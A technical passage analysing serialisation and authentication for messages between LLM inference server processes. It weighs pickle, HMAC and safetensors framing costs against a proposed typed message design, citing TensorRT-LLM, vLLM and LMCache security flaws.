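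Authentication has to cover every channel. *Security Issue Fix cherry pick* (yibinl-nvidia, 2026), a change by an Nvidia developer, extended it to more channels and was merged into version 1.2 in March 2026. The code turns authentication on only if it finds a key. An automated reviewer warned that the program might reuse an old connection object that had a different key or no key, because it identified these objects only by their network address.

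The same change restricted how TensorRT-LLM unpickles its handles for weights in GPU memory. The new unpickler permits certain built-in names and any name from modules that match `torch.*`, and the result has to be a list. This gives weaker protection than the allowlist in PyTorch's weights-only loader, because the pattern admits many functions unrelated to weight handles, including some that load and run other code.

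Two flaws published in 2026 illustrate the remaining risks. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-24220* describes a visual generation server in TensorRT-LLM that deserialised unauthorised ZeroMQ messages. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47472* describes a flaw in the inter-process messaging layer that could let an attacker with access to the same user account trigger deserialisation and possibly run code. An HMAC does little to stop such an attacker if the key is in an environment variable, because a Linux process can usually read the environment of other processes under the same account.

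Even so, authentication is worth adding to a server that still needs pickle. It takes much less work than defining a schema for every message, and it keeps out strangers who find an open socket.

### Safetensors as a message format

The safetensors library's `save` function turns a dictionary of tensors into bytes without writing a file, and `load` turns the bytes back into tensors. The layout is the same as on disk, so "w" takes 88 bytes as a message. The loader's checks on sizes, offsets and overlaps also run when the receiver loads the message.

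LMCache, a program that stores KV caches so that inference servers can reuse them, has used safetensors in this way. In 2024, LMCache's code included a class called `SafeSerializer`, which did the following:

1. It copied the tensor from the GPU to main memory if necessary.
2. It arranged the values in one continuous block, since safetensors can't store strides.
3. It called `save` with the tensor under the name "tensor_bytes".

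The receiving code called `load`, took out the tensor of that name and converted it to the dtype it expected.

KV caches are so large that the safetensors header adds almost nothing to their size. For example, a model might have 32 layers, each with eight heads that store 128 keys and 128 values per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for 256 tokens takes 33.5 MB, and the safetensors length field and header add about 100 bytes.

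LMCache seems to have moved away from safetensors. The guide for KServe, a system for running models on clusters, lists only two serialisation methods for LMCache's remote storage, "naive" and "cachegen". LMCache's *KV Cache Compression* describes a newer design that stores raw bytes unless the operator transforms them, for instance by encrypting them or by rounding 16-bit numbers to 8 bits to halve their size. A safetensors header is redundant if the program already records each block's shape and dtype elsewhere.

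For smaller messages, the cost depends on how much data shares a header. Between layers, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 F16 values and a single token number need these headers:

```
{"h":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096],"data_offsets":[0,8192]}}
{"t":{"dtype":"I64","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

| Part of the message | Hidden state | Token number |
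|---|---|---|
| Length field | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| JSON header | 60 bytes | 54 bytes |
| Padding to a multiple of eight | 4 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Data | 8,192 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Total | 8,264 bytes | 72 bytes |

The hidden state needs 72 bytes of framing, less than 1% of the size of its data, while the token number needs 64 bytes of framing, eight times the size of its data. vLLM's MessagePack layout would describe the hidden state in 14 bytes, and MessagePack can store any token number below about 4.3 billion in at most five bytes.

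A server that sent 10,000 token numbers a second, each in its own safetensors message, would add only 640 kB of framing per second, which wouldn't overload a network. Creating and parsing 10,000 JSON headers a second would probably matter more. Sending tokens in batches could reduce both the framing and the header processing. A tensor with 256 token numbers has 2,048 bytes of data, and framing adds 72 bytes, or 3.5%.

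Safetensors also requires more copying than vLLM's separate buffers. `save` copies the header and all the tensors into one new block of bytes, so the sender briefly needs memory for two copies of the data. For a message with several large tensors, this copying could take far longer than processing the header.

### A possible design

A server could use safetensors' rules for describing tensors without using its file layout for every message. The following design is hypothetical, though vLLM already uses several of its features. Each message would have one control part, followed by a separate part for each tensor's raw bytes.

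The control part would be a MessagePack or Protocol Buffers message with a fixed schema. It would contain a protocol version, a message type from a fixed list, a request ID and any settings. It would not contain the names of Python modules, classes or methods. Remote calls would use numbers from another fixed list, such as 1 for reloading the weights, and each would have its own typed arguments.

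Developers would first install any new function on the workers as part of a software package, which an operator can review, sign and pin to a version. This is slower than sending the function in a message through `collective_rpc`, so research teams might want a separate mode for experiments, on a cluster that handles no outside requests.

The control part would list each tensor's dtype, shape and length, as a safetensors header does. The receiver would have to match every description to exactly one part, with no parts left over. This would have the same effect as the safetensors rule against overlaps and gaps. The sender could still pass each tensor to ZeroMQ without copying it.

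The receiver knows which model it is running, so it could set much tighter limits than a general-purpose file loader can. Suppose the model has hidden states of 4,096 F16 values and processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. A message with hidden states would have to meet these conditions:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control part | at most 64 KiB |
| Number of tensors | 1 |
| Dtype | F16 |
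| Shape | [n, 4096], with n from 1 to 8,192 |
| Data | exactly n × 8,192 bytes, so at most 64 MiB |

The receiver would check the dtype and shape before it multiplied any dimensions or reserved memory for a new tensor. A shape such as [2³², 2³²], whose product overflows a 64-bit integer, would fail immediately. vLLM already checks images before it allocates memory for the decoded picture, and rejects any with more than about 179 million pixels.

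ZeroMQ receives all the parts of a message before it gives the application the first one. An attacker could therefore fill the memory with a huge part before the receiver can check the descriptions and reject it. ZeroMQ has an option that disconnects a sender whose message part exceeds a chosen size, but it is off by default. The developers would need to set it on every socket and also limit how many parts a sender can put in one message.

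The design would accept only dense tensors, which store every value. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* shows the danger of accepting sparse tensors, which list only the positions and values of their non-zero elements. vLLM let users send prompt embeddings, which are tensors that replace text, and opened them with `torch.load`. PyTorch 2.8.0 no longer checked the positions in sparse tensors by default, so an attacker could supply a false position and make vLLM write outside the tensor's memory when converting it to dense form. A description with only a dtype, a shape and a length cannot specify such positions.

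Authentication and encryption would happen in the connection, below the message format. The processes could use TLS, the protocol that protects websites, with a certificate for each process, or CURVE, ZeroMQ's own encryption. If each process had its own key, the receiver could give senders different permissions. For example, a worker could be allowed to return results but not to order other workers to reload their weights. A single HMAC key shared by all the processes wouldn't allow this, because any process could use it to pose as another.

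As with any data-only messages, a compromised worker could still send wrong numbers that met every condition.

### What such a design cannot do

Putting the safetensors header first makes streaming difficult. A hidden state's shape can be available before its values, so a custom program could send the header early and the values as they become ready. The library's `save` function can't do this, because it needs all the values first. A language model's answer is harder to stream, because nobody knows its length in tokens beforehand. The server would have to send each piece in a separate control message, as inference servers already do when they stream text to users.

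The design also can't carry arbitrary Python objects. Developers would have to write conversion code for each new type, and some objects, such as SGLang's custom logit processors, can't be usefully represented as data. A server could offer a fixed set of processors and let users choose one by name, but then users could no longer write their own.

Direct transfer between GPUs would still be much faster than safetensors for large tensors. A safetensors message has to pass through main memory, so LMCache's old serialiser first copied the tensor from the GPU. LMCache can now transfer KV caches over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, or with RDMA, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without using that machine's processor. *LMCache* (2025) attributes the program's performance to moving data in batches and overlapping transfers with calculation. It reports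 up to 15 times the throughput of vLLM in some tests, though that figure also reflects the work saved by reusing caches.

These transfers send values without a serialisation format, so both processes have to agree on the shape, dtype and destination beforehand. The encryption in the proposed design wouldn't cover these transfers, so operators would still need an isolated network.

Developers can change how control messages are sent without slowing data transfers between GPUs. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, TorchRL, uses Ray for remote calls and NCCL to send new weights between GPUs, and its documentation notes that developers can replace Ray with any other system for remote calls. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*, vLLM's PyNcclPipe similarly sent the KV cache directly between GPUs and passed control messages through functions that sent and received Python objects. The unpickling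 flaw was in the control messages, so vLLM's developers could have replaced those with typed data and left the GPU transfers unchanged.
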